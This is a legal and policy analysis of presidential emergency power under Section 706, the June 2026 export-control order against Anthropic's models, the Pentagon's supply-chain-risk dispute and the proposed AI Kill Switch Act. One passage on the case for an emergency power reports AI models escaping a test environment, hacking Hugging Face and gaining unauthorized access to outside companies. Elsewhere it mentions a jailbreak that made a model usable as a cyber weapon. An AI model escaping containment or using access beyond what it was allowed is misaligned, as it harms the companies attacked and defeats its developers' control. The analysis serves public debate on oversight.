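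Congress would have even less control over the wire power. A proclamation of a threat of war is not a declaration of national emergency, so it is probably not subject to the yearly expiry or to the special rules that let a member force a vote on ending an emergency. Section 706 has its own clause on concurrent resolutions, but *Chadha* makes that clause doubtful and Congress never replaced it. The six-month time limit starts only when the threat of war ends, and the president would presumably say when that was. Goitein's premise that Congress cannot readily end the power is therefore sound, and it is stronger for the wire power than for most of the laws in her guide.

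### What courts would review

Courts have been reluctant to question whether an emergency exists. Goitein explained in her testimony that judges in the border wall cases would not examine the basis for Trump's emergency declaration. Instead, they considered whether the wall qualified under the spending law he had invoked, which covered only military construction.

More recent cases about wartime language show the same pattern. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, which Goitein wrote in October 2025, discusses Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows deportations during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". Several courts held that they could interpret those words but had to accept the president's account of the facts. A Fifth Circuit panel went further and held that no invasion or incursion had occurred, but the full court agreed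 to rehear the case. In Oregon, a judge Trump had appointed blocked him from sending the National Guard to Portland, writing that deference did not mean ignoring the facts on the ground.

By September 2026 Goitein could point to four Supreme Court cases, including the one on tariffs, in which Trump had acted under a declared emergency. In each, she told Abramsky, the Court held that the law Trump relied on did not give him the power he claimed, without deciding whether the emergency was real. She was cautiously optimistic that courts would quickly block attacks on the coming elections, a more hopeful view than her 2019 scenario, in which the Supreme Court gave way.

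A court following this approach would probably accept a proclaimed threat of war and then ask what Section 706 allows. On that question, the owner of an AI data center would have a better defense than a carrier ordered to close its cables. *Youngstown* would not help the carrier much because the president, unlike Truman, could rely on a statute. Goitein's fictional Supreme Court majority makes this point.

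In her testimony, she also found it hard to imagine the justices using the major questions doctrine against emergency powers over the military or law enforcement, although the Court had used it to stop Biden from canceling student debt under an emergency law. The later tariff ruling is consistent with her view, because tariffs are economic measures. However, *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech*, an Executive Functions newsletter article about the radio power, argues that the doctrine would weigh heavily against using that power to punish broadcasters. It is unclear which view fits the wire power, because Congress tied that power to war, but using it now would disrupt a large part of the economy.

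Courts may also be too slow. The Supreme Court did not rule on Wilson's 1918 takeover of the telephone system until 1919, after the fighting had stopped. If a president cut off a website or an AI service for the last two weeks of an election campaign, a later judgment against him would not undo the effect.

### Whether a president would use it

Goitein's remaining premise is that presidents will be tempted. She acknowledges that the evidence was against this for most of the period since 1976. In her testimony, she says presidents showed considerable self-restraint, apart from routinely using IEEPA for sanctions, and that nearly 70 percent of the powers in the guide had never been used. She dates the change to the border wall declaration, and also criticizes Biden for using the COVID-19 emergency to forgive student loans. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of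 his second term, almost all of them, in Goitein's view, to get around Congress.

Officials also appear to have kept Section 706 ready for use. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages from the George W. Bush Presidential Library about "presidential emergency action documents". These are secret draft orders that the government first prepared in case of a Soviet nuclear attack. At least one draft implemented Section 706, and the Bush administration apparently added three more on it. A National Security Council official noted that the law was "very broad" and reached beyond the common carriers that the FCC regulates.

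No draft has become public, so it is unknown whether any covers the internet. The official's notes, though not a legal opinion, weaken the argument that Section 706 is a forgotten law that no president would think to use. Conaty likewise writes, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the Bush administration rediscovered the law as a possible tool against terrorism.

A better reply is that presidents have not used the wire power since the 1940s, despite several wars and the attacks of September 2001. Sanctions declarations have become routine, but proclaiming a threat of war to use this power would alarm allies and markets, and the country named might respond. The president would also disrupt businesses and voters who support him, since they use the same networks.

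The duty to compensate owners is a weaker restraint. It could make the takeover in Goitein's scenario expensive, and the seizure of a large AI data center very expensive, but it does not apply if the government only closes a facility. Even after a takeover, Congress would face the cost later, when the president might already have got what he wanted.

### The Brennan Center on AI

Neither Goitein nor the Brennan Center is known to have applied Section 706 to AI. The Center's June 2026 analysis of AI policy does not mention the law. It covers an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and a dispute that began before any testing had started. In that dispute, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apparently after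 another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards.

The Brennan Center objects to how improvised the administration's control was. It complains that the order did not settle who would decide whether a model was safe, that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff, and that companies and presidential advisers could influence decisions privately. It also points to an earlier dispute in which the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power.

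The Center still wants officials to keep "leverage to slow or halt" the release of new capabilities while they strengthen the country's defenses. It asks Congress to set testing standards and a clear line of responsibility, and notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test, and perhaps license, advanced models. This is consistent with Goitein's warnings, since she objects that one person can invoke emergency powers and nobody can easily make him stop. But the Center is discussing the release of new models, so its analysis should not be read as support for a presidential power to shut down models already in use.

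The dispute with Anthropic also suggests that Section 706 might not be a president's first choice. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of the most capable models, without any proclamation of a threat of war.

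## Civil-liberties objections to shutting down AI, and narrower alternatives

The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an emergency shutdown of AI. It did not rely on Section 706, but it gave critics of a shutdown power a concrete example.

### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching the models. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users worldwide within hours.

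The government did not publish the exact legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. He finds this plausible but uncertain, because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software.

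The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

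Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went back to only about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Rozenshtein had already called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch advanced models on and off.

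Rozenshtein and Maldonado write about government power over AI, while critics of Section 706, such as Goitein, write about the internet. Applying either set of objections to an order against an AI service under Section 706's power over wire communications is therefore an inference.

### Lawful speech and access to information

People use AI models mostly for lawful purposes, such as looking things up, drafting arguments and writing software. Shutting down a popular model would stop these uses along with the one that alarmed the government. Anna Eshoo, then a Democratic representative from California, made a similar point about communications networks when she proposed limits on Section 706 in 2020. Her office's summary, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, calls shutting down a network "an extraordinary infringement of rights".

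The government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They found that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, which was to prevent China from collecting users' data, and that it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

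The TikTok case shows that national security can justify closing a service that millions of people use to speak. But Congress wrote that law with TikTok in mind and left the owner a way to keep the app running. A president using the wire power would act alone under a 1942 law and would not have to offer the company any way to reopen. A court applying the same test might ask why he had to shut down a whole model to stop one dangerous use.

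It is less clear how the First Amendment applies to what an AI model writes. Unlike TikTok, which carries videos that people made, a model composes its own answers, and courts have not settled whether those answers are protected speech or whose speech they would be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. That right is well established. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

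The best reply to the speech objection is that the government would be shutting down the model because of its conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because prostitution was taking place there, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. Shutting down an AI agent that is breaking into hospital computers would be similar. The reply is weaker when the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for an attack, because the government would then be shutting down the model over its output.

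### Punishing a disfavored company

A president could also use a shutdown power against a company he dislikes. The best evidence on this is the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, though that dispute was about government purchasing, not shutting down a model.

In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, supported Anthropic's challenge.

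Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Just after the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that a deal was "very close". Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

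A month later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different procurement law. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The trade group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. The courts have therefore not agreed on how far to trust the government's reasons.

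The evidence that the June order was retaliation is weaker. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, while still fighting Anthropic in court over the designation.

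Defenders of an emergency power can reply that the First Amendment already forbids retaliation, and that Lin enforced it despite the government's appeals to national security. A company closed under Section 706 could bring a similar claim, but it might stay closed while it sued. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. A president can use the wire power only after proclaiming a war or threat of war, so his lawyers would probably ask a court to weigh the harms the same way.

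### No hearing beforehand

Section 706 does not require the president to warn an owner or hear its side before closing a facility. The June order was similar in practice. Maldonado says the government presented its evidence orally. She proposes written notice, a chance to respond and correct the problem, fixed deadlines and a way to appeal.

Lin's ruling shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. The Pentagon's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic has no access to the model once it is running in a Pentagon system, so it cannot change it or shut it down. The company could have explained this before the designation, but it learned the factual basis for that decision only through the lawsuit. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process.

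Some emergencies, however, leave no time for a hearing. Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before one is held, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the immediate closure of mines that inspectors found dangerous, because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Stopping an AI agent that was copying itself across networks would be at least as urgent.

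This reply justifies only postponing the hearing. Section 706 provides no hearing after a closure either, so the owner would have to go to court. Ordinary users would have an even weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew their home's approval for federal funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. People who lose access to an AI service are in much the same position.

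### Harm to people who pose no danger

The June order covered only two models from one company, but British lawmakers noted that hospitals, businesses and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the order also hurt people defending computer systems against attack. An order to close a shared data center, or the cables that serve it, could do more damage because it would also cut off customers who had never used the model.

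Maldonado also expects longer-term harm. Businesses may hesitate to rely on American models for important work, and foreign buyers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. She therefore thinks the government should show that a dangerous capability is not already available elsewhere before ordering a shutdown, because if it is, the shutdown would do this harm without making anyone safer.

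A president could reduce the harm by giving narrow orders, but Section 706 does not require this and may not allow every narrower step. A narrow order can also have broad effects, as the June order did even though it was aimed only at foreigners.

Maldonado proposes that the government first tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a deadline to fix the problem. If that failed, officials could restrict the dangerous capability or limit who could use the model. They would order a full shutdown only as a last resort, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. She points out that Mythos 5 came back under restricted access, so a narrower remedy was available. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that every AI model has flaws that need patching, so finding one is not by itself a national security crisis.

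### The case for an emergency power

The argument for a shutdown power became stronger in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies after a vendor wrongly gave them internet access.

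Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a regulator might need to stop several companies at once and has no infrastructure to do so. A company might also be slow to switch off a profitable product, or refuse.

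The July incidents show that AI systems can act outside their developers' control. They are weaker evidence that a government order would have helped, because it would have helped only if officials had noticed the breach before OpenAI did, or if OpenAI had refused to act. But even some people who want to limit these powers accept that the government needs some form of them. Eshoo's office conceded that a president might one day need authority over communications networks. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block models that outside testing found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism.

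### Two narrower designs

Eshoo's 2020 bill, the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, would have amended Section 706. It would have allowed a president to act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, using narrowly tailored measures and the least restrictive means available. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the president would have had to notify congressional leaders and senior officials before acting or within 12 hours. Without that notice, the order would have lapsed after 12 hours.

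Under the bill, an order issued with notice would have expired after 48 hours unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including a quarter of the minority party in each. Today, by contrast, opponents who want to end the wire power need enough votes to override a veto. Unlike Section 706, the bill also offered compensation to companies and their customers for losses from a closure, but it never passed.

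Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a different approach in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The details here come from a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Wire power today | 2020 bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclaimed state or threat of war | The same, plus an imminent and specific threat to life or national security | A "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage |
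| Target | Any facility for wire communication | The same facilities, by the least restrictive means | AI systems that used over $100 million of computing to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year |
| Decision-maker | The president | The president, then Congress | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
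| Review | No special procedure | A vote in Congress within 48 hours, and a later report by Congress's auditors | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, and one to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to a year in prison for individuals and a $5,000 fine for companies; up to 20 years for those intending to harm the country | No change | A civil fine of up to $20 million a day |

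H.R. 9917 fits AI better than Section 706 because it targets the model rather than the building or the cables. It requires a proportionate response, which could be as small as suspending one account. It also does not require a threat of war, so it could cover a rogue agent with no foreign government behind it. But the company would have to obey while it appealed, and its petition would automatically fail if the secretary did not decide it within five days.

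The jailbreak behind the June order probably would not count as a covered incident under H.R. 9917. Public accounts describe a person getting around Fable 5's safeguards, with no deaths, large losses or loss of control. Even if the bill had been law, the government would probably still have needed export controls, so the bill would not have provided the standard that Rozenshtein found missing.

### Objections to the AI Kill Switch Act

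Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers' proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would shut AI down, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides but less clear about when a shutdown would be justified. Its thresholds for deaths and damage apply to only one kind of covered incident. Another kind, a "loss-of-control scenario", includes a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions.

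The bill might also fail to cover the incident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI test. Supporters could argue that the breach was no longer part of the test once the models reached the open internet, but this is unclear from the draft.

Another objection is that a mandatory shutdown control would attract attackers. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, the security analyst Luke O'Grady (2026) compares the control to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. O'Grady worries that someone could use a shutdown control to take down AI systems that banks or power grids depend on. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at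 risk, whereas a shutdown control puts the service at risk.

This objection is not very strong for models that companies run on their own servers. The bill requires a company to keep the ability to stop its own model, and does not give the government a way to stop the model directly. Anthropic showed in June that it could stop its own model within hours. The objection is stronger for models running on a customer's systems. Anthropic cannot shut down Claude inside the Pentagon, and requiring it to have that ability would create the kind of remote access the Pentagon said it feared.

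At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to lead their caucus, and he wanted the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Moran has also introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days.

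H.R. 9917 would leave Section 706 unchanged, because the draft amends only the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and does not mention the Communications Act. A company might argue that by creating a specific procedure for AI, Congress had ruled out using the older law. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court gave some weight to Congress's earlier refusal to authorize seizures like Truman's. But the draft does not make its procedure exclusive, so a president who had proclaimed a threat of war could still try to use Section 706's power over wire communications.
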